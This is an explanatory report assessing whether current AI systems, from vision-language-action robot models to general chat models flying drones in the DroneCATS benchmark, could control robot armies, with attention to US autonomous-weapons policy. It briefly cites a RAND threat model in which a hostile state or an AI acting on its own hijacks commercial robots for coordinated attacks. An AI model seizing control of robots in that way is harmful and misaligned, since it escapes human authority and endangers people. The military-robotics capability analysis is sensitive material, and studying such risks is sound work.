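# Do current AI systems show the general capabilities needed to control robot armies?

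## What controlling a robot army would require

A robot army is a large, mixed force of ground, air or sea robots that work toward a common military goal. Whoever or whatever directs it has to steer many machines at once, decide what each one should do, divide the work among them, plan ahead, react to an enemy, and keep the force operating when radio links fail. The open question is how much of this the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 could do, especially general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are trained on broad data and handle many kinds of task from instructions.

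Part of the interest comes from a fear that robots could be hijacked. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND warned that a single software update might put millions of robots under the control of an AI-enabled adversary. They worry most about robots that can move around, manipulate objects with their hands, and run a very capable model on their onboard hardware. In their worst case, a hostile state or an AI acting on its own uses robots bought for ordinary work to carry out coordinated attacks on infrastructure.

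The warning from Vermeer and colleagues assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can. They treat AGI as something that may arrive in future, though experts disagree about when. An AI that fits that description can run a robot army more or less by assumption, so the paper is a useful account of what might go wrong but not evidence that present systems could control a robot army. In a footnote, Vermeer and colleagues also exclude robots that a state builds and sends to war itself. This matters less for the question of capability than it seems, because a hijacker has to hack into the robots first but then faces the same job as a general.

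The US military wants such forces for itself. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command which, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, would build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the US military. The command is still a plan. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operational capability. The mission in that memo is mostly to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly. It does not specify who or what would direct them in a fight.

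### The parts of the job

Suppose a commander gives 100 robots one order: secure the bridge by dawn, and keep it open for two days so that a supply convoy can cross. The force has 40 small quadcopters with cameras, 10 larger drones that relay radio signals, 30 wheeled vehicles (some of them armed), 10 tracked machines with arms for clearing wreckage, and 10 boats. The example is invented, but the mix is close to what the US Army is asking for. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Army guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous systems for reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, long-range fire and resupply by boat, along with combat vehicles.

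Each of the 100 machines first has to move without crashing or getting stuck. That takes closed-loop control, in which the robot senses, acts and senses again, so that each action corrects for the result of the last. This control is limited by latency, the time between a sensor reading and the action based on it. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second with a latency of half a second covers 7.5 metres before it reacts to anything, which is far enough to hit a nearby bridge cable. Arms add a different difficulty, since a tracked machine dragging a wrecked car off the roadway has to manage its grip, its footing and the weight of the car at the same time. The force also has five kinds of body, and software that flies a quadcopter well is of little help in controlling a boat.

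The AI system then has to turn the order into actions. "Secure the bridge" leaves out steps such as checking the deck for damage, watching both banks and blocking the approach roads, and it does not define when the job is finished. A human lieutenant fills those gaps from training. The order also has unstated limits, such as keeping the bridge standing and not treating a family in a van on the east ramp as the enemy. An AI system has to infer all of this from a sentence, a map and some camera images. It also has to match words to objects, so that "the barricade" means the pile of concrete and not the lorry parked beside it.

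Dividing the work among the robots is also difficult, because the number of possible assignments grows so fast. With just four jobs (watch, block, clear, relay), there are 4^100 ways to assign 100 robots, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Most of these would not work, since a boat cannot clear a roadway, for example, and the software only has to find a good assignment, not the best one. But it has to find a new one whenever a battery runs down or a vehicle breaks an axle, and any of the 4,950 pairs of robots could get in each other's way. A group of robots is called a swarm when a person commands it as a group and the robots' software divides the work.

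Holding the bridge for two days requires planning over hours and days. The quadcopters have to take turns charging. The planner has to remember that the north bank flooded at midnight, notice that charging is falling behind schedule, and drop a plan that has stopped working. Small errors add up over a long plan. If a plan has 20 consecutive steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and mistakes can't be repaired, the whole plan succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. The planner therefore needs to be good at noticing mistakes and recovering from them.

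Unlike terrain, an enemy can adapt to the plan. It might use a decoy to draw the armed vehicles to the wrong bank of the river, or wait and learn when the quadcopters land to charge. The planner therefore has to reason about what the enemy knows and expects, and sometimes has to choose a less efficient plan because it is harder to predict. A system could be excellent at planning around terrain and timetables but bad at planning against an opponent, so the latter needs separate evidence.

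Finally, the force has to do all of this in a contested environment, where an enemy jams or disrupts communications, satellite navigation or sensors. A quadcopter can't use a model on a remote server if it loses its connection. The model could run on the robot itself, but a small drone can carry only enough hardware and battery for a smaller model. Vermeer and colleagues see a possible safeguard in this constraint, arguing that a robot without the hardware for a large model is probably less useful to an adversary who has one. All the other skills have to work despite poor links and little computing power. For example, a way of dividing the work that needs constant radio contact may fail once the jamming starts.

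### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Nothing so far requires one AI to do the whole job. A narrow system is software built or trained for one kind of task, such as tracking a vehicle or holding a formation. In principle, an engineer could build the bridge force entirely from narrow systems, such as a flight controller, a route planner, a program that assigns jobs, and a tracker. This combination can be fast and comparatively easy to test, but it handles situations its designers didn't plan for poorly. If the quadcopters found three hundred refugees walking across the bridge and nobody had written a rule for that, the combined system would have no good way to work out that the operation should wait. A general-purpose model might work it out, because its training data includes material on refugees, bridges and the laws of war, but only tests can show whether it would do so reliably.

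The claim that machines can run a robot force needs separate evidence from the claim that general-purpose AI can. If a swarm of narrow systems captured a bridge, that would be strong evidence that machines can run a robot force, but almost no evidence that general-purpose models can. A chatbot that wrote an excellent plan for capturing the bridge would show some general ability, but not the ability to make robots carry out the plan.

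A general-purpose model could take part in three quite different ways. The first is to steer the robots directly. Robotics researchers have a specialised kind of network for this, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Latency and onboard computing limit direct steering the most, because the model has to produce new outputs quickly and continually for every machine it steers.

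An AI system could instead act as a commander model, giving orders to other models that each operate one robot. For example, it might send six vehicles to the east ramp while faster software on each vehicle handles the driving. A delay of a few seconds in choosing the orders would then do little harm, but the orders would still have to get through the jamming.

A general-purpose model could also write the robots' software beforehand and stay out of the fight. The robots would then run a narrow system that needs no link to the model but lacks whatever ability the model had to improvise. Vermeer and colleagues treat this route as a separate risk. Their policy options include one ban on AGI inside robot controllers and another on AGI that builds or downloads controllers without direct human authorisation. The Pentagon already has rules for AI-generated code in general. Under guidance in force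 since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, such code counts as "unverified input", and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

### How much the humans do

Human involvement can vary widely. At one extreme, a person flies or drives each machine by radio, and the bridge force needs up to 100 pilots. In the arrangement usually called a human "in the loop", software handles movement and observation, but a person approves or rejects each important action beforehand, above all firing a weapon. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can stop the machine, but it acts without waiting for approval. With no human involved, the robots continue from the original order alone. An impressive demonstration can fall anywhere on this scale, and it is often hard to judge one without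 knowing what the people in the background were doing.

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank candidates and time the shot. A particular formation of tanks would count as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model would not. The directive also defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which a person can interrupt before they do unacceptable damage. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with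 operator-supervised.

Under the directive, an armed vehicle in the bridge force that fires only at the one truck its operator marked is semi-autonomous. The same vehicle becomes an autonomous weapon if it has a standing instruction to stop any armoured vehicle on the east ramp. The directive does not cover the unarmed quadcopters and boats. These classifications do not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

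So the definition depends on who picks the target and does not require general intelligence. By the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack radar emitters. Just Security points out that this arguably made it an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's technical sense, though its capabilities were very narrow. What a system is permitted to do also matters. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril as able to run an entire mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage.

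The US directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop a myth. An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category, such as supervised defences against incoming attacks on a base.

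The Department of Defense's definitions don't clearly cover a commander model, because they define an operator as a person. If a commander model picks out the truck and a vehicle shoots at it, no operator has selected the target, and the two together look like an autonomous weapon. That is an inference from the wording, and Just Security considers it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions would fall. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Terms like these had already come up in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued publicly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

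### Three questions to ask of each ability

One genuine success shows that a task is possible for an AI system, but little more. A filmed success may have come on the fortieth attempt, so it doesn't show how reliably the system can do the task.

Reliability is usually measured by the success rate, the share of trials in which the system reached the stated goal under the test's own criterion. The criterion matters because "reached the bridge" and "reached the bridge without anyone helping" can give very different rates. For a large force, the chance of success also depends on how many robots the plan needs. If each of 100 robots succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all 100 succeed together only about 37 per cent of the time. A sensible plan does not need all 100. If it needs any 80, robots that each succeed just 90 per cent of the time will supply enough in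 more than 99.9 per cent of attempts. Both figures assume that failures are independent. If every robot runs the same model, one blind spot, such as fog or an unfamiliar camouflage pattern, can stop all of them at once, including the spares.

A system controlling a robot army would have to work under field conditions. Developers do much of their testing in simulation, and the difference between a system's performance there and on physical hardware is called the sim-to-real gap. Tests on physical hardware also fall short of field conditions if the test range is dry and every radio works. Directive 3000.09 sets a tougher standard, requiring weapons to function as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and degraded communications alongside ordinary software errors. By that standard, a weapon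 that cannot do its job because the enemy jammed its radio has failed, even if it worked the day before.

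## Controlling one robot's body

Each robot in an army has to control its own body before anything can direct the group. Engineers now train neural networks for this in two ways. They can train a large vision-language-action model (VLA) on examples from many robots, so that it can attempt whatever task a person describes in words, or they can train a small network on a single kind of movement, such as flying through gates, until it does that extremely well. Most of the evidence on general physical skill comes from VLAs, while most of the cases where robots beat people come from small networks.

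### From camera images to movements

*Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of 183 contributions, divides a VLA into three main parts. A visual encoder converts camera images into lists of numbers. A vision-language backbone combines those numbers with the written instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. An action head converts the backbone's output into movement commands.

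A VLA may be able to handle unfamiliar things because its developers have already trained its backbone on images and text from the internet. It can recognise a towel, for example, before it has been trained on any recording of a robot touching one. The internet training covers physical contact much less well. Sa and colleagues point out that such backbones recognise objects but cannot predict contact forces or how a material will deform.

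The action head usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. For a robot with two arms, each with seven joints and a gripper, one command takes 16 numbers, so a chunk of 50 commands has 800. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk and takes new images, and then the network computes the next chunk. This repeats until the task is finished or time runs out.

A recent example is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model with about five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). About four billion are in the backbone, which comes from Google's Gemma 3, and 860 million are in the action head. The model takes input from up to four cameras. For longer jobs, a second network breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door", and a third can generate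 a picture of how the scene should look after each step. A simple conventional controller then drives the joints to the commanded positions.

### Learning from demonstrations

Much of the training data comes from people who steer robots by remote control while software records the images and commands. The simplest way to learn from these recordings is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. Training minimises this loss:

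$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\|\pi_\theta(o,\ell)-a\|^2\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is what the robot observed, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a$ is the action the person took. The network $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and outputs the action $\pi_\theta(o,\ell)$. The double bars denote the size of the difference between the two actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the demonstrations. The loss is small when the network's actions are close to the person's.

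Small mistakes can take the robot into positions no demonstrator was ever in, where its mistakes get bigger. Predicting actions in chunks helps a little, because the network makes fewer separate decisions. Training with squared error also works badly when there are two good options. If half the demonstrators steer left around a post and half steer right, the action with the lowest average squared error is to go straight into the post.

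Flow matching, which many newer VLAs use, avoids this averaging by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into a chunk. In training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a random chunk $\epsilon$ of the same size. It picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$$

At $\tau=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the demonstration. The straight path from one to the other has the constant velocity $A-\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict that velocity from the mixture:

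$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|v_\theta(A^{\tau},\tau,o,\ell)-(A-\epsilon)\|^2\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity the network predicts, and the average is over demonstrations, noise and values of $\tau$. The other symbols mean the same as before.

Suppose a chunk has just one number, the demonstrated action is 1 and the noise is −0.2. The right velocity is then 1.2, and four steps of a quarter each take the number from −0.2 to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A different starting number might lead to the other good option, so the robot passes the post on the left or right instead of hitting it. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses this method, also with four steps, in a VLA of 552 billion parameters. Its backbone runs only once per chunk, and the smaller action head runs at every step.

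### How long a robot moves without looking

At $f$ steps per second, a chunk of $H$ steps takes $H/f$ seconds to carry out. Suppose someone puts a hand in front of the arm just after the robot takes its images. If the robot finishes the whole chunk before it takes new images, its movements can't take account of the hand for almost $H/f$ seconds. The conventional controller keeps correcting the joints during that time, but only towards positions that the VLA computed from images taken before the hand appeared.

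π0.7 outputs 50 steps at a time, and most of the robots that Ai and colleagues tested run at 50 steps per second, so a full chunk would leave the robot unable to react for up to one second. In practice they carry out only 15 or 25 steps before the model uses new images, which cuts the wait to 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Computing the new chunk takes another 38 to 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. In the slowest case the total is about 0.63 seconds. That is usually fine for folding a shirt, but a quadcopter at 15 metres per second would travel more than nine metres in that time. The older π0.5 has a similar delay in *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), where it carries out eight steps at 20 per second and therefore looks every 0.4 seconds.

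Checking the camera after every step would be safer, but at 50 steps per second the model would have only 20 milliseconds to respond, and even the fastest version of π0.7 needs 38. Flow matching adds to the delay because it repeats its computation several times for each chunk. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's recent actions instead of from noise. Ai and colleagues also let the robot continue with the old chunk while the model computes the new one. This keeps the arm from stopping between chunks, but the robot still doesn't detect the hand any sooner.

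### Unfamiliar homes, objects and bodies

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. These figures come from the company that developed the model. If they are accurate, most of the model's skill carries over to new tasks, though it is less reliable on them.

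The most striking test of π0.7 used a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. The model folded shirts on them with an 80 per cent success rate. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, steering the same arms by remote control, managed 80.6 per cent over 30 trials. The operators had never folded shirts on these arms and got no practice, and the test did not compare the robot with a person folding by hand. With only 30 trials, a measured rate near 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 63 to 90 per cent.

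The model also adapted its movements to the new body. People folding shirts with the smaller arms usually approached the cloth at a tilt, while π0.7 gripped it from straight above with the larger ones. This goes beyond replaying recorded movements, and it matters for a force made up of different kinds of robots. But switching from one pair of arms to another is a much smaller change than switching from an arm to a boat.

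Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 follows instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Across 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, it did clearly better than the company's earlier models. The score is the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, which can make long jobs look easier than they are. A robot that follows each instruction 90 per cent of the time would complete a sequence of six only 53 per cent of the time, if failures are independent.

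The air fryer is a harder case, because Physical Intelligence had not collected demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in one. When researchers simply told the robot to load the potato, it made a few false starts and did part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) puts the success rate at 5 per cent without instructions and 95 per cent with human guidance. The researchers then used the coaching instructions to train the network that breaks a job into steps, after which the robot did about as well without the coach. So a person can teach the model a new job by talking, which takes much less work than steering the arms, but someone who knows how the job works has to coach it first.

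It's also hard to tell whether a task is new to a robot. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that they often can't establish whether a task is unseen, because related skills may be in the data under another label. This matters a lot for predicting what happens in a place unlike any in the data, such as a burning bridge, though it may not matter much to a user as long as the robot does the job.

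Other researchers found a steeper drop with π0.5. In simulated tasks, *Embodied Interpretability* reports success rates of 59 per cent on tasks the model had trained on and 24 per cent on tasks it had not. The success rate was 29 per cent on new tasks that resembled the old ones and 17 per cent on those with a different structure. Because π0.5 is an older model and the tasks are different, these results don't refute those for π0.7, but they show how much a model's measured ability to generalise depends on how far the test is from its training data.

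Adapting a model to each job is still normal practice. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data and run it on the company's servers. The company claims only that its models reduce the data and effort a new application needs.

### Comparisons across laboratories

Each developer chooses its own tasks, objects and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, tried to fix this with blind tests at seven universities. An evaluator sets up a scene of their choice, writes an instruction, and runs two models one after the other without knowing which is which. The evaluator then gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which did better.

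Evaluators ran 612 such comparisons among seven models. To check the method, they also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials on physical robots. The blind comparisons matched the ranking from all those trials much better than a conventional test did, even though that test gave each model 44 trials on 17 fixed tasks. This is a good reason to be careful with any developer's results on a short list of tasks.

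A common way to turn such comparisons into a ranking gives each model a rating $\theta$. The probability that model A beats model B is then

$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

If model A's rating is one point higher than its rival's, A should win about 73 per cent of the time. Atreya and colleagues add terms for the difficulty of each task, since two models both failing a very hard task is little evidence of which is better. But the ratings are relative, so a model could win most of its comparisons by failing less badly than its rivals.

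RoboArena is independent of any single laboratory but not fully independent of the developers, since at least three of its authors also worked on π0.7. All its tests use the same kind of arm with a two-finger gripper. The models ran on remote servers. Atreya and colleagues found the extra latency negligible because the objects mostly stay still, but it would matter more for a robot chasing something.

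The chip company NVIDIA publishes absolute success rates from RoboLab, its own simulated benchmark, and says that the ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. Its humanoid-oriented model GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 42 of 420 trials in one part of the benchmark (10 per cent), 42 of 840 in another (5 per cent) and 6 of 220 in a third (2.7 per cent). π0-FAST, a version of Physical Intelligence's older π0, succeeded in 23.3, 8.8 and 6.4 per cent. The two models ranked 19th and 18th, so these results do not represent the best available systems, but both models are well known and both failed most of their trials. NVIDIA also has no obvious reason to make its own model look bad.

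The top rankings on robotics leaderboards change often. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by a former organiser of a robotics competition, compares three public leaderboards and finds that no model ranks first on all of them. The tasks in RoboLab and RoboArena are mostly picking things up and putting them down. The post also reports that some teams that volunteered to assess models for RoboArena often did not complete all the evaluations they were assigned. RoboArena's leaderboard now marks models with few trials.

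The best VLAs can do a wide range of household jobs, often reliably when the job is familiar, and they have started to apply their skills to new objects and to robots with similar bodies. The tests provide very little evidence about outdoor work, such as dragging a wrecked car through mud.

### Racing drones and walking robots

Narrow controllers look much better than VLAs when speed matters. Their developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The aim is to find parameters $\theta$ that maximise

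$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over many attempts by the network. Nearly all of these attempts can take place in simulation, where a crash costs nothing. The network also doesn't have to copy anyone, so it can become better than every human demonstrator.

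*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on a seven-gate course and won 15 of 25 races. Swift used only its own camera, motion sensors and onboard computer, and it reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with roughly 220 for expert pilots. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi and then beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League. It had a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 kilometres per hour.

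Swift's network could not have used that skill for anything else. Its inputs were the drone's own motion, the position of the next gate and its previous command. Its outputs were thrust and rates of rotation. Training rewarded it for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view, and penalised it for crashing. It had no input for an order such as "watch the north bank", and its reward would not have taught it to recognise a bank. A new course also needs new training, or at least new gate positions. Even on the course it was trained for, Swift needed the surroundings to look as they had during training, and unlike the human pilots, it had not learned to recover after a crash.

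Engineers train walking robots in much the same way. They simulate many copies of the robot on slopes, steps and slippery ground, and vary details such as friction and weight so the controller doesn't rely on any one setting. By 2022, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich had completed an hour-long mountain hike in about the time recommended for people. Similar methods let humanoids run and dance. These movements, and even backflips, show that a robot can balance, but learning them doesn't teach it other tasks, such as opening a door.

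For a robot army, the narrowness is less of a handicap than it sounds. A drone needs to fly to wherever it is told, and a separate program can do the telling. What the racing results do not supply is the ability to take on a new physical job at short notice, and VLAs are the main attempt to provide it. (A few VLAs output flight commands for drones, though most of the research is on arms.)

### The dispute over touch and data

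Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that the current approach will give robots skilled hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that people rely heavily on touch when they handle things, and that a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone. Videos of people at work don't record touch, so if he is right, more video would not solve the problem. Brooks also argues that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had first found good ways to capture and prepare sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

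Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries that robots have too little training data. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models. Robots have no comparable dataset. The blog post on leaderboards attributes part of π0.5's lasting success to tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data, which many newer competitors lack. But 100,000 years is about 876 million hours, so by this crude measure language models still have at least several thousand times as much data.

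An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of robot movement. A VLA also starts from a backbone that can already recognize a shirt, so it doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. Goldberg's estimate shows that robotics doesn't yet have enough data to copy how language models are trained, but not how much data a useful robot needs.

People who expect larger datasets to work can point to the results for π0.7. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20 per cent of their robot data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20 per cent. They also trained the model on clumsy and failed attempts, labelling each one for speed, quality and mistakes, and then asked the trained model for fast, high-quality work. Adding lower-quality data improved the model's laundry folding when the attempts were labelled, but could make it worse when they weren't. The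 Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence considers this training recipe more important than the architecture. Sa and colleagues likewise find that variety of data helps generalisation more reliably than volume does.

The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 goes further in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), comparing the progress of a model called Gen1.5 to the run-up to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that showed the benefits of scale. In its main example, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana across the table and swept with it. However, one example is little evidence of how often the robot could improvise like this.

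The other proposed sources of data are simulation, video and practice. Simulation clearly works for flying and walking. It is less convincing for hands, because cloth, cables and friction between fingers are hard to simulate accurately. Video of people is plentiful, and π0.7's training data includes some filmed from the wearer's point of view, but it has the gap that Brooks describes. Practice means that the robot records its own attempts and learns from them. Sa and colleagues see this as the main way to get beyond what demonstrations can teach. Goldberg similarly wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell, so that the robots collect data while they work.

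The shirt-folding result counts against a strong version of Brooks's argument, since Ai and colleagues describe a robot that takes in camera images and joint positions, with no touch sensing. It counts less against his actual claim about hands with human-like dexterity, because a two-finger gripper folding a flat, visible shirt avoids many of the situations where touch matters most. A better test would be a task where the camera can't see the fingers, such as feeling for a strap beneath a collapsed seat.

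At the bridge, that problem would mainly affect the ten tracked machines with arms. The quadcopters, wheeled vehicles and boats mostly avoid touching anything, and narrow controllers can already move them without a large dataset of skilled handling. If Brooks and Goldberg are right, the robots could still fly, drive and watch the river, but people might have to clear the wreckage.

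## General-purpose models in charge of a single robot

A general-purpose model can operate a robot without first being trained on demonstrations for that robot. It can either choose every action while the robot is working, or write the control software beforehand and take no further part.

### Letting the model choose every move

The drone team at NAVER Cloud, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER, has tested the first approach in most detail. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, ran ten models through a benchmark called DroneCATS. The drone takes a picture with its forward camera. The model receives the picture, an instruction such as "go to the white car", its own last five actions and a fixed set of rules, and replies with one of four actions:

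- **Go** picks a point in the picture and a distance to fly towards it.
- **Rotate** turns the drone on the spot by up to 90 degrees.
- **Think** keeps the drone hovering while the model works through a short checklist before its next action.
- **Finished** declares that the drone has arrived.

A conventional rule-based controller carries out the action, the drone takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

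To carry out "go", the controller has to turn a point in a flat picture into a direction in space. For a picture $W$ pixels wide, from a camera with a horizontal field of view $\phi$, it computes

$$f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\phi/2)}, \qquad d_{\text{right}} = \frac{p_x - W/2}{f}\,d$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $p_x$ is the pixel column of the chosen point, $d$ is the distance ahead that the model gave, and $d_{\text{right}}$ is how far the point lies to the drone's right. The simulated camera has 1,280 columns and a 90-degree view, so $f$ is 640. If the model picks a point in column 960 and a distance of 10 metres, the point is 5 metres to the right. The drone turns towards it and flies at most 3 metres before it takes the next picture. So the model decides where to go, but conventional software still keeps the drone in the air.

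The benchmark has four types of task. In "approach", the target starts in view and stays still. In "search", it stays still but starts behind the drone. In "track", it starts in view and moves, and in "search + track", it starts behind the drone and moves. A run succeeds only if the model declares arrival while the target is visible and the drone is close enough, usually within 5 metres outdoors or 2.5 metres indoors. Flying past the target doesn't count, which is sensible because a robot that doesn't detect that it has arrived can't report back or start its next job.

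Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest success rate, 64.4 per cent over 160 simulated runs. The rate was 57.5 per cent for Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 2, 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 46.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Park and colleagues flew every episode twice, and the two results for a given model and task type differed by 5 percentage points on average, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. They set extended reasoning to the lowest level each company allows, because the delay from a single long answer can be enough to lose a moving target.

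Smaller models often reached the target but failed to declare that they had arrived. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, got close enough in 63.1 per cent of its runs but succeeded in only 21.2 per cent. In one run it was within range by the seventh step and still hadn't declared arrival after 83 steps. GPT-5 had this problem less often, getting close enough in 71.2 per cent of runs and succeeding in 55 per cent.

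Park and colleagues compared these results with scores on SysBench, which tests whether models follow rules they receive at the start of a conversation. Across nine models, the SysBench score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share of a model's arrivals that became successes, but only 0.62 with how often the model arrived. The sample is small, but it suggests that the smaller models' trouble with declaring arrival has more to do with following written rules than with flying.

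The benchmark barely penalizes the opposite mistake, declaring arrival too early, because a wrong declaration doesn't end the run. Qwen3.5-27B declared arrival an average of 39.4 times per run, compared with 5.7 for Claude Opus 5. A commander who had to act on those reports would soon stop believing them, so in this respect the success rates overstate how useful the models would be. The rates are still lower than in some earlier work. Park and colleagues cite a system called See, Point, Fly, in which an outside rule ended each flight and the strongest models succeeded every time, though on different tasks.

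### The cost of a slow answer

Gemini 3.7 Flash took a median of 3.5 seconds per decision, including the time to get an answer from Google's servers. The outdoor targets in the simulation move at 0.3 metres per second, much slower than a person walks, so they cover about 1 metre while the model decides. A car at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) would cover about 52 metres in that time and could easily have left the picture.

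The latency also limits how fast the drone can follow. If it has to wait for each decision before it moves again, its average speed is at most

$$\bar v = \frac{s}{t_{\text{move}} + t_{\text{latency}}}$$

where $s$ is the length of one step. A full outdoor step in the simulation covers 3 metres in 2.5 seconds. With Gemini 3.7 Flash the drone therefore averages no more than 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5, which answers in 1.4 seconds. Neither could keep up with a person walking at a normal pace. Part of this comes from the benchmark's own speed cap of 1.2 metres per second. Raising the cap would help the drone catch up, but it would also fly further on the basis of an old picture.

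The results by task fit this explanation. Gemini 3.7 Flash was clearly the best at approaching stationary targets, with a success rate of 87.5 per cent, but its rate fell to 47.5 per cent on targets that moved and started out of view, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-5. When Park and colleagues removed the "think" action, the average success rate on moving targets rose from 29.1 to 37.8 per cent across the ten models. They caution that removing it also changed the prompt, which may account for part of the gain.

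Park and colleagues then repeated the test on a physical drone, a small DJI Tello, in two indoor rooms. They tested five models on 20 flights each. The targets included an egg, a white umbrella and a toy plane pulled along the floor, and the moving ones travelled at only 0.15 metres per second. A flight succeeded if the model declared arrival within 1.5 metres of the target.

Gemini 3.7 Flash found nine of its ten stationary targets but none of its ten moving ones. Claude Opus 5 found four of the stationary targets and two of the moving ones. A fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Edge, which has only two billion parameters and answers in 0.6 seconds, had the best overall result, at 55 per cent.

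| Model | Median latency | Success rate, simulated | Success rate, real | Distance covered by a target at 0.3 m/s | Distance covered by a target at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 64.4% | 45% | 1.05 m | 52.5 m |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 46.2% | 30% | 0.87 m | 43.5 m |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 s | 57.5% | – | 0.60 m | 30 m |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 s | 55% | – | 0.42 m | 21 m |
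| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 0.6 s | 31.2% | 55% | 0.18 m | 9 m |

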